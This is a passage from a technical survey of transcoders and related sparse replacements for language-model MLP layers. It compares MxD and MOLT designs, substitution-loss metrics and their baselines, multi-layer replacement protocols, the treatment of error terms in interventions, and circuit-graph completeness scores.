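The experiments suggest that language models are closer to the favourable case. Boix-Adsera trained sparse mixtures to imitate the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M on activations from Wikipedia text. The mixtures explained more of the output's variance than small ordinary MLPs with the same number of active neurons. For Pythia-410M, this advantage almost disappeared when Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance replaced the real activations. So the success of sparse replacement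 depends on structure in the inputs beyond their mean and covariance.

However, real activations are only approximately sparse in any known dictionary, and the theorem does not cover the error caused by the part of the input that doesn't fit the dictionary. The size of this part has to be measured for each layer.

Later layers may also dampen much of a transcoder's error. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* finds an effective rank of only 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B from its first block to its last, which means that most small changes early in the model barely affect the final vector. The error can still matter, because effective rank gives little weight to small responses, and a small response is enough to decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

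### Replacements with a higher rank

Researchers have tried three ways to lift the rank limit, of which the skip transcoder is the simplest. Its extra matrix W_skip allows the transcoder's Jacobian to have full rank, but W_skip is the same for every input, so the features must still supply the token-specific part of the layer's local map. Matching the layer's Jacobian J exactly would require J − W_skip to have a rank no higher than the number of active features. The skip connection should therefore help most when the layer applies roughly the same linear operation to all tokens. For a Pythia-160M transcoder with 32 active features, it cut the loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73%. Paulo and colleagues think that with the skip connection, the features no longer have to redundantly approximate a linear map.

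#### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, make each sparse unit a full matrix. Their Mixture of Decoders, or MxD, computes

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ φ(Eᵀx)

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and φ(Eᵀx) is a dense hidden layer with as many units as the original layer has neurons. Each expert n has an activation a_n and its own matrix W_n. Only K of the activations are above zero on any token.

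Storing these matrices separately would be hopeless. The 86,000 or so experts for one layer of Llama 3.2 3B would need 2.16 trillion weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead derive all of them from a shared matrix D:

W_n = D diag(c_n)

The only parameters specific to expert n are the entries of the vector c_n, which rescale the columns of D. If none of these entries is zero, diag(c_n) is invertible and W_n has the same rank as D. The trained experts' ranks averaged 99% of the maximum possible.

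They compared MxDs with transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. MxDs and transcoders had equal numbers of weights, and all three were trained on 480 million tokens. The model's loss was lower with MxDs at every K. At the smallest values of K, the normalised squared error of MxDs was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. Skip transcoders also did worse than MxDs, despite having slightly more weights.

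Rank explains only part of this. In a separate test with K = 32, Oldfield and colleagues limited the rank of the experts while keeping the number of weights the same. The loss rose as the rank fell, as the theory predicts, but stayed far lower than with transcoders. The low-rank experts also had a dense hidden layer, which transcoders lack.

The dense layer makes the low error harder to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues show that the formula can take another form:

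MxD(x) = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊗ (Dᵀ φ(Eᵀx))

The factor on the right is an ordinary MLP layer, and the experts only multiply each entry of its output by some number. An MxD would have zero error with K = 1 if E and D were copies of the original layer's weights and a single expert, with every entry of c_n equal to 1, were always active at strength 1. It would explain nothing, because it would just be the original layer. Trained MxDs are less extreme, but they tend to learn one expert that is active across tokens and performs a common base transformation.

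Individual experts still did about as well as transcoder features on tests of whether a single unit can pick out something like a news topic, and amplifying them steered the model's text about as well. These results are evidence about when an expert is active and what it promotes, but explaining how the layer computes its output still requires understanding thousands of dense hidden units. Oldfield and colleagues also note that they tested no model above 3 billion parameters, that choosing the experts adds computation to every token, and that a poor learning rate can leave many experts unused.

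#### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a design without a dense hidden layer. A MOLT, as they call it, computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The dot product of the input with e_t determines whether transform t is active. When active, it multiplies the input by the limited-rank matrix U_t V_t. The rank of the MOLT's Jacobian can be as high as the sum of the active transforms' ranks, so ten active transforms of rank 64 can give a Jacobian of rank 640, while a transcoder with ten active features can give one of rank 10 at most.

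The best mixture Lindsey and colleagues found used transforms of five ranks. For every transform of rank 512, it had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so that each rank received about the same share of the weights.

Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) and transcoders with matching numbers of weights on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The MOLTs had a much lower squared error at a given L0. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million features. The transcoders also seemed to stop improving at the largest scales, although the researchers warn that poor tuning might be the cause.

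The Jacobians come from a different model, with 18 layers. MOLTs had substantially higher alignment than transcoders at the same L0, which fits the rank argument. Transcoder alignment also seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. This does not follow from the rank argument, because the ceiling depends on the number of active features and not on the width.

However, a comparison at equal L0 favours the MOLT, because L0 counts active units and one MOLT transform has many more weights than one transcoder feature. With vectors of 3,584 entries, a feature has about 7,000 weights and a rank-64 transform has about 460,000. Ten transforms may therefore be a longer explanation than a hundred features.

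Lindsey and colleagues found it easy to see when a transform is active, but harder to interpret what it does to its input. For example, one transform responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. A transform has no fixed output direction, so they needed SAE features before and after the layer to describe its effect. Even then, many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. They call the results preliminary and say more work is needed to conclude that MOLTs are better than transcoders.

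The two groups also disagree about rank. Oldfield and colleagues think experts must be full-rank to imitate the layer most closely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms are more likely to have narrow, understandable roles, but say they have not compared the two designs enough to know. If both are right, using full-rank experts to reduce the error makes each unit harder to explain.

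### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

A replacement with unlimited rank could still compute the layer's output in the wrong way, because training compares outputs only at the recorded inputs. If a function h is zero at all of those inputs, then TC and TC + h have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere. The transcoder's form rules out many choices of h, but not all.

Addition is a realistic example. Lindsey and colleagues found transcoder features that each handle one specific sum, such as 6 + 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. A table with one feature for each of the hundred pairs of digits would give the same answers as a single transformation that works for all pairs, so both would get the same score from a loss based on outputs. Lindsey and colleagues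 consider the table accurate in a sense, but say that it misses important structure and that describing the whole model this way would take an astronomical number of features. A wider transcoder has room for more such tables, which might be why alignment got worse with size in their experiment.

More text doesn't necessarily reveal whether a transcoder's features respond to the same input directions as the layer. Suppose the layer responds to one direction, and a second direction is always present to the same degree as the first in ordinary text. A feature that responds to the second direction will then produce the right output on ordinary text, including held-out text. To expose the mistake, a researcher must change one direction without the other, or find unusual text in which the two are present to different degrees.

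The starting weights can determine which of several solutions training finds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders of about 260,000 features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When the encoder vectors started at random, 11% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the input direction of one of the layer's neurons by the end of training. When they started from the neurons' directions with some noise added, 92% did. Training reached the same loss both ways, though faster from the neuron directions. The loss therefore did very little to determine which directions most features respond to, even though researchers reading a circuit rely on those directions to explain what made a feature active.

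Training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output would remove some of this freedom. For example, it would penalise a feature that responds to the wrong one of two correlated directions. But having few active features limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian, and therefore how close the match can be. Training would have to give up the layer's weaker responses to get the strongest ones right. That might be desirable if the weaker responses are mostly side effects of superposition, as Olah suspects. But singular values measure only the size of a response, and a small response could still be part of the computation.

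## Evidence from held-out text: what the substitution costs

The standard test of a transcoder is to replace the MLP layer with it and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### The substitution test

The researcher runs the original model on text that the transcoder did not train on and records the average loss. They then run the model on the same text again, but at the chosen layer they add TC(x) to the residual stream instead of MLP(x). The rest of the model keeps its weights, and later layers process the altered residual stream as usual. The loss increase is the second average minus the first.

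Since TC(x) equals MLP(x) − e(x), replacing the MLP with the transcoder has the same effect as keeping the MLP and subtracting the error term e(x) from the residual stream. So the test measures how much worse the model's predictions get without the error term.

The transcoder has to be tested on text it wasn't trained on, because a wide enough one could memorise its training data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a transcoder with a separate feature for every vector it trained on. It could match the layer on all its training text with one active feature per token, but it would explain nothing and would probably do badly on other text.

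Even a fairly large error in one MLP layer tends to raise the loss only slightly. The likely reason, given in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), is that a single layer usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Suppose the layer's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector it is added to, and the error is 30% as long as the output. The FVU is then about 9% (if the average output is near zero), but the error is only 3% as long as the vector that later layers receive. A small loss increase may therefore reflect the size of the layer's contribution more than the quality of the transcoder.

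### How the baseline changes the impression

A loss increase of 0.03 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.00, the model with the transcoder has 3.03, and the model with the layer's output set to zero has 3.30. A researcher could report that the loss rose by 1%:

(3.03 − 3.00) / 3.00 = 0.01

or that the transcoder recovered 90% of the loss:

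(3.30 − 3.03) / (3.30 − 3.00) = 0.90

Both figures are correct. By the second, a tenth of the layer's benefit to prediction is missing, although the first makes it seem that almost nothing is. The 1% looks small partly because most of the 3.00 has nothing to do with this layer. Some of it is uncertainty about what a writer will say next, which no model could remove.

The 90% recovery figure depends on how the researcher disables the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues replace the layer's output with its average, which usually raises the loss less than setting it to zero because later layers still receive the part of the output that is the same on every token. If using the average gave a loss of 3.15 in the example, the same transcoder would have recovered 80%.

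The choice matters even more for SAEs on the residual stream, where setting the vector to zero destroys everything the earlier layers have computed. For one such SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the residual stream ablated, which gives a score of 0.99. But 12.44 is about the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. An SAE that raised the loss by 1 would be terrible but would still score 0.89.

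*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar case with transcoders, which replace all the MLP layers at once in a version of Pythia-410M for identifying cell types. The loss rises from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when the MLP layers are removed. By the second formula the transcoders recover 79% of the loss, and the paper concludes that they capture significant MLP functionality. By the first formula the loss rises by 87%. The increase of 2.15 means the model typically gives the correct token less than an eighth of the probability it gave before. A loss of 12.67 is worse than guessing uniformly from Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so almost any replacement would look good by comparison.

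### The first comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the substitution test on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several transcoders with different L1 penalties, and several SAEs on the output of the same MLP layer. They measured the model's loss with each one substituted in, using the same 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They plotted loss against L0 and compared the curve through the best transcoders with the curve through the best SAEs.

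The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger ones. This is better than one might expect, because an SAE's task is easier. When a researcher inserts an SAE, the original MLP layer still runs and the SAE only has to reconstruct its output using a few features, whereas a transcoder has to compute that output from the layer's input.

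However, the comparison favoured the transcoders in one respect. Dunefsky and colleagues had limited computing power, so they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for the SAEs. They searched for good penalties separately for each, but they accept that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings.

They also checked whether people could interpret the features. They shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE for the same layer. For each feature, they looked at the text on which it was most active and judged whether there was a pattern, without knowing which network the feature came from.

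| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features on each side, chance would often produce a difference of three, so 41 against 38 is no evidence that transcoder features are easier to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude only that the two are about equally interpretable. Among the interpretable features, 16 of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with six of the transcoder's. This larger difference is less likely to be due to chance, and it may mean that the transcoder had more features that depend on context.

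This rating used a different SAE from those in the loss comparison. It reconstructed the layer's input, because Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the SAE and transcoder encoders to take the same input. The raters also looked only at the strongest activations, and a feature's pattern may be much less clear when it is weakly active.

### Later comparisons

Paulo and colleagues gave every network the same L0. These are their results for Pythia-160M with 32 active features. The last column is how often a language model could tell, from a written explanation of a feature, whether the feature was active on a text.

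| Replacement | Loss increase | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.10% | below 78.7% |
| Plain transcoder | 1.23% | 78.7% |
| Skip transcoder | 0.73% | 80.9% |

The plain transcoder's features were easier to explain than the SAE's, but substituting the transcoder increased the loss slightly more. The difference in loss is small enough that another training run might reverse it. Still, it does not support the earlier impression that transcoders beat SAEs on loss. It also shows that the network that increases the loss less does not necessarily have the more interpretable features.

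The skip transcoder did better than the SAE on both counts, and its advantage in loss was larger on Gemma 2 2B, where the loss rose by 0.53% with the skip transcoder and 1.60% with the SAE. But some of this advantage comes from the dense matrix W_skip, which no feature accounts for. The SAE can't fairly be given the same help, because an SAE with a dense linear map from its input to its output could copy the input and would need no features.

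Lieberum and colleagues got a worse result for plain transcoders. They trained a set for Gemma 2 2B with JumpReLU and found that, at equal L0, these raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP layers' output. This reverses what Dunefsky and colleagues found on GPT-2 small, and Lieberum and colleagues list four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may not work as well as SAEs on larger models or newer designs, such as those with gated MLP layers.
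- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two groups may have made a mistake in its code.
- Other details of training may matter, such as the low learning rate that Dunefsky and colleagues used and their lack of any method for preventing dead features.

The gates are a plausible cause, since a plain transcoder has to approximate products with sums of simpler units. But if the small deficit on Pythia-160M is real, they can't be the only cause, because Pythia's MLP layers have no gates. Tuning is at least as likely, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose their learning rate for transcoders, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders almost exactly as they had trained their SAEs.

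The benefit of the skip connection has held up better. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for Gemma 3 with and without skip connections, and the skip versions had a lower FVU at a given L0.

### Loss measured in training compute

A language model's loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can represent a great deal of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring how much computation it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the altered one, as a fraction of the computation used to train the original.

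Bushnaq and colleagues call this share "pretraining compute recovered" and read it off the original model's own training curve. They find the point in training at which the original had the altered model's loss, and report how much of the training was complete by then. Their model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters:

| Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|
| 2.71 (original model) | 100% |
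| 2.72 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 3.02 | 8.0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues made the altered models in this table by splitting the weight matrices into many small pieces and running the model with different selections of them, so none of the altered models contain transcoders. But the conversion from loss to compute depends only on the original model's training curve, so a transcoder that gave the same loss would get the same percentage.

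The model reached a loss of 2.84, which is less than 5% above the original, after about a quarter of its training. Compute then nearly doubled twice, and each doubling lowered the loss by about 0.07. At that rate, the hypothetical increase from 3.00 to 3.03, though only 1%, would be equivalent to losing about a quarter of the training.

In the best-known measurement of this kind, from 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4's residual stream. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, yet the same SAE scored 98.2% when measured against setting the residual stream to zero. The example is useful because it shows how differently the two measures can rate the same loss. The 10% figure doesn't indicate how much a transcoder would raise the loss, because an error in the residual stream affects everything the earlier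 layers have computed, while an error in one MLP layer's output affects much less.

This measure can also mislead, because a model with a tenth of the training is worse at nearly everything, while a model with a faulty replacement layer might have lost one ability and kept the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that comparing percentages across models assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. If one model trained long after its loss had almost stopped falling, even a tiny loss increase would count as losing much of its training compute.

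### Replacing several layers at once

Circuit tracing uses a transcoder at every MLP layer, so the cost of replacing one layer is only part of what matters. Once several transcoders are in place, the researcher has to decide what input each of them receives. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- **Single-layer:** one transcoder replaces one MLP layer, and every other layer stays as it was. The researcher repeats this for each layer and averages the results.
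- **Clean-input:** transcoders replace all the MLP layers, but each receives the input that its layer had in the original model.
- **Error-propagating:** transcoders replace all the MLP layers, and each receives the residual stream with the errors of the earlier transcoders in it.

Only the error-propagating version can run without also running the original model. If every transcoder matched its layer exactly, the loss increase would be zero under all three protocols. A set of transcoders with a small loss increase under one protocol and a large one under another therefore cannot have learned the layers' functions exactly.

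Bushnaq and colleagues trained BatchTopK transcoders on their four-layer model with 8, 16 or 32 active features. They minimised the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, rather than the usual squared error. They trained a separate set under each protocol, then tested each set under the other protocols.

| Trained under | Tested under | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
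| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | about 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four layers replaced | about 0.56 to 0.99 |

An increase of 2.9 cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about an eighteenth of what it was. Bushnaq and colleagues think transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another. With error-propagating training, for example, a later transcoder can learn to correct the regular mistakes of an earlier one. When it is given clean inputs, it still makes those corrections, which are now errors.

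The transcoders trained one at a time could not learn to compensate in this way, and they were the most robust. Even so, their errors seem to do a little more damage together than separately. Multiplying the single-layer results of 0.13 to 0.19 by four gives 0.52 to 0.76, which is somewhat below the range measured with all four layers replaced.

Most transcoders, including those of Dunefsky and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues, are trained on squared error, one layer at a time and with clean inputs. The most extreme figures in the table therefore don't apply to them. But they share a weakness with the single-layer set: they never train on inputs that contain other transcoders' errors. Those errors can also build up over many more layers in a model with dozens of layers than in one with four.

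Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which splits the weights into pieces, increased loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders increased loss less when they were tested under the same protocol used in training. The method's consistency is partly a result of its training, which switches off varying combinations of pieces and so covers situations like all three tests.

Training a transcoder directly on the model's predictions can make substitution less damaging to those predictions, but it may also produce features that are less reproducible and less coherent. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice from different random starts and matched each feature with the most similar one from the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained on squared error and 0.44 for those trained on KL divergence. In a test where a language model had to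 spot the one text that didn't activate a feature, the pieces from their own method did about as well as squared-error transcoders and better than KL-trained ones. For a few of their networks, McDougall and colleagues use both objectives, adding a short final stage of training on squared error and KL divergence together.

### Text unlike the training data

McDougall and colleagues evaluate their networks by default on the same kind of text they trained on. This is a reasonable starting point, but a researcher may want to use a transcoder on code, conversations or another language, where the loss increase could be high even if it is low on ordinary web text.

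Lieberum and colleagues tested this with SAEs for Gemma 2 by measuring the loss increase on different parts of the Pile. The increase was smallest on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because they are so formulaic, and largest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suspect the increase was largest there because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. A transcoder might have more trouble than an SAE with unfamiliar text, since it has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, while the SAE receives the true output and only has to reconstruct it.

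Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B work on the chat version. On 1,024 responses from the chat model, the loss increase was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the FVU was higher. They suggest that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on next-token prediction, so missing them raises the FVU but hardly changes the loss. If they are right, the loss is a poor test of whether an SAE captures what chat training changed.

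Inserting the base model's SAE into the chat model sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Lieberum and colleagues' explanation is that chat training teaches a model to write good responses, but not to predict what users will type. The SAE may have restored some of the predictive ability that this training damaged. The altered model was therefore behaving less like the one under study, even though a negative loss increase would usually be read as a perfect result.

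### What an average loss can't show

An average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to rare events. Suppose a transcoder lacks a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 as a result. The model now gives the correct token less than a hundredth of its former probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005, too little to notice when rounding to two decimal places.

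A test on a particular task can reveal a gap in performance that the average loss can hide. Dunefsky and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 37. When they replaced an important MLP layer with its transcoder, the model did not fully match the original's performance. Few sentences on the web end this way, so the difference would barely change the average loss.

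A wider transcoder can also reach a lower loss on held-out text by dividing a smaller one's features into narrower ones, without capturing any new concept that the layer represents. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a transcoder of about 4,000 features with one of about 32,000, they found that 57% of the smaller one's features had at least two close matches in the larger one. Much of the extra width had gone into dividing features in this way.

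A larger error also does not always affect predictions more, so a replacement can leave a large error and still change the predictions little. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and loss as they made SAEs wider at a fixed L0, but TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other kinds with the same squared error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a more extreme case, in which the layer's own most active neurons, after a learned linear correction, gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a much higher FVU.

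A small increase in loss does not show that a transcoder has the right mechanism, because held-out text usually contains the same correlations as the training text.

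## Evidence from interventions on features and inputs

A researcher can intervene by changing one thing inside the model, such as the activation of a single feature, and recording what happens to the output. This can break the correlations in ordinary text.

### What to do with the error term

Anyone who changes a feature also has to decide what happens to the error term. Say the layer receives the input x when the model runs normally on a prompt. The researcher then runs the model again with some changes. If they changed something in an earlier layer, this layer now receives a different input, x′. They may also edit the features of this layer's transcoder, replacing the activations z with z′. The edit changes the transcoder's output by

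Δ = W_dec (z′ − z)

The layer's output in the second run depends on how they treat the error term:

| Error term | Layer's output |
|---|---|
| Dropped | TC(x′) + Δ |
| Held at its original value | TC(x′) + e(x) + Δ |
| Recomputed | TC(x′) + e(x′) + Δ = MLP(x′) + Δ |

Dropping the error tests whether the features alone can perform the layer's computation. But substituting the transcoder alters the model before the researcher edits any feature, so it can be hard to separate the effect of the edit from the damage the substitution causes.

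Holding the error fixed removes that damage. The model starts from its original activations, and the output shows what the transcoder predicts the edit will do. Recomputing the error means running the real layer on x′ and adding Δ, so the output shows how the real model responds to that shift in its activations.

Suppose a layer outputs a single number. On the original prompt, the layer gives 10 and the transcoder gives 8, so the error is 2. After a change in an earlier layer, the real layer gives 6 and the transcoder gives 5. If the researcher drops the error, the output falls from 8 to 5, and if the researcher holds the error fixed at 2, it falls from 10 to 7. The predicted fall is 3 either way, but the real output falls by 4.

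The difference between holding the error fixed and recomputing it is e(x′) − e(x). This is zero at the first layer the researcher edits, because that layer's input hasn't changed yet. In later layers, it is the part of the MLP's response to its changed input that the transcoder gets wrong. Comparing the two treatments therefore tests mechanistic faithfulness more directly than any loss on ordinary text does.

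If the researcher changes nothing, holding the error fixed reproduces MLP(x) by definition, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues compare a model built this way to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because a Taylor approximation usually matches the function's slope at that point as well as its value. Holding the error fixed guarantees only the value, and the slope comes from the transcoder alone, so it may differ from the MLP's.

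Setting a feature to zero subtracts its whole contribution from the output, even if the layer's actual output in that direction was smaller. If the features overshoot the layer's output, the error term contains a correction of the opposite sign, which remains after the feature is removed.

### How features are linked into circuits

A circuit is a set of features together with the effects they have on one another. Take a feature j in a later layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier layer makes a separate contribution to the feature's input. With normalisation set aside, an earlier MLP layer contributes

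enc_j · MLP(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) (enc_j · dec_i) + enc_j · b_dec + enc_j · e(x)

Each term in the sum is the direct contribution of one earlier feature, calculated as an activation times a dot product. Dunefsky and colleagues assume the transcoder approximates the layer well enough to replace it, which amounts to leaving out the last term.

The error term can matter even when the FVU is low. Suppose the layer contributes 3.0 to feature j. One earlier feature, with an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.4, supplies 2.0. Another supplies 0.2, and the bias supplies nothing. The remaining 0.8 comes from the error term. An error of the same size could contribute nothing if it had a different direction relative to enc_j, and the FVU does not measure that direction.

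Features can also affect features at later token positions, through attention. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by a fixed matrix W_OV, so the contribution by this route is

(attention weight) × (activation of i) × (enc_j · W_OV dec_i)

To trace a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. They start from one feature, find its strongest contributors, then the strongest contributors to those, and so on, discarding the weaker ones at each step.

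Reading circuits from the dot products alone, without running the model, risks interference. All features share the same residual stream, so two of them can have a large dot product even if they are never active together. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections were between features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, though some of those pairs may be active together on other text. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the lists much easier to read, but the results then depend on particular text again.

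### The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to trace the circuit for sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already studied the task at the neuron level and found that MLP10, the eleventh of the model's twelve MLP layers, was important.

The transcoder circuit for a single prompt was consistent with this. It gave a lot of weight to features in MLP10, whose input came mostly through one attention head in the layer before. Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 versions of the sentence, one for each two-digit number, and looked at the MLP10 features whose activations varied most. These features respond to years in a certain range and raise the probability of later years. When they followed the strongest connections back through the attention head using only the weights, they also found two-digit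 numbers among the top tokens, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

To compare features with neurons, they took the 100 MLP10 features and the 100 MLP10 neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts. They kept the top k of each, set all the others in the layer to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. The transcoder runs omitted the error term.

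With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. That feature raises the probability of all years about equally, so it doesn't help distinguish later years from earlier ones. The drop disappeared when this feature was removed.

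This is decent evidence that features give a shorter description of what the layer does on this task than neurons do, though the comparison isn't perfect. Variance is a crude way to choose the units that matter, as the 24th feature shows, and a better ranking might have helped the neurons more. Setting about 3,000 neurons to zero also removes their average output, some of which the transcoder may keep in its bias. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the harmful feature only after seeing the results, so the curve without it doesn't fairly predict how the method would do on a new task.

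The study says less about mechanism, because it compares only outputs, on 100 almost identical sentences.

### Error nodes and graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer transcoders, so most of their results do not describe a transcoder for a single MLP layer. They also trained per-layer transcoders for comparison, and a few results cover both.

The researchers first tried dropping all the error terms. When their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, replaced every MLP layer, the most probable next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The per-layer transcoders did worse. The prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original model was right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a substitute whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time isn't much use for explaining the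 original, so for individual prompts they hold the errors fixed and add them to the graph as error nodes.

Error nodes have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

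Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. For both, the researchers take the absolute value of every contribution to a node and rescale these values to add up to 1. For example, a node might then get 80% of its input from features and tokens and 20% from error nodes.

- **Completeness** is the average share of input that does not come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
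- **Replacement** is the share of influence on the output that goes all the way back to the tokens of the prompt without ending at an error node.

A token might drive one feature, which drives a second, which drives the output. If each step gets 80% of its input from this chain and 20% from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 and replacement is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.51. Replacement falls with every added step because it multiplies the shares along the chain, while completeness counts each step separately.

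Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoders (10 million features in total) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so per-layer transcoders don't seem to leave much more unexplained at each step than cross-layer ones. But their paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If every step had the completeness in the table, the replacement scores would be about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, respectively, which are close to the measured scores. The agreement could be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but path length looks like the main reason for the gap in replacement scores.

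Many of the extra steps are repetition. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path went through seven Copenhagen features. If the transcoder at any of those layers had missed the feature, the path would have broken. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated features into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may repeat the step, and cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model needs.

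The graphs that people read are also less complete than these scores suggest, because researchers remove the weaker nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Neither score measures whether the features have the right mechanism, because transcoders with no error on a prompt would score 1 on both no matter how they computed their outputs.

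### Comparing perturbations with the real model

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a graph correctly shows causal effects by changing features in the real model. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

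Part of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, as they point out, because with attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the product of fixed weights that the graph already contains. The informative cases are indirect. If feature A drives B and B drives C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C also falls depends on how the real MLP layers in between respond.

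In an addition example, one of two predictions was right. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as predicted from 9 + 9. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, which does not end in the 2 predicted from 6 + 6.

These case studies are also easy tests to pass. The researchers usually changed a group of features at once, and they tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed much, which they attribute to the features capturing only part of each mechanism. In one example, reversing a feature's sign had a minor effect, and they had to multiply the feature by −5 to see a clear one.

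The researchers ran a broader test that did not require choosing which features to study. They made the same change to the real model and to the replacement, with the error terms held fixed and attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. They used three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last the closest to what happens naturally.

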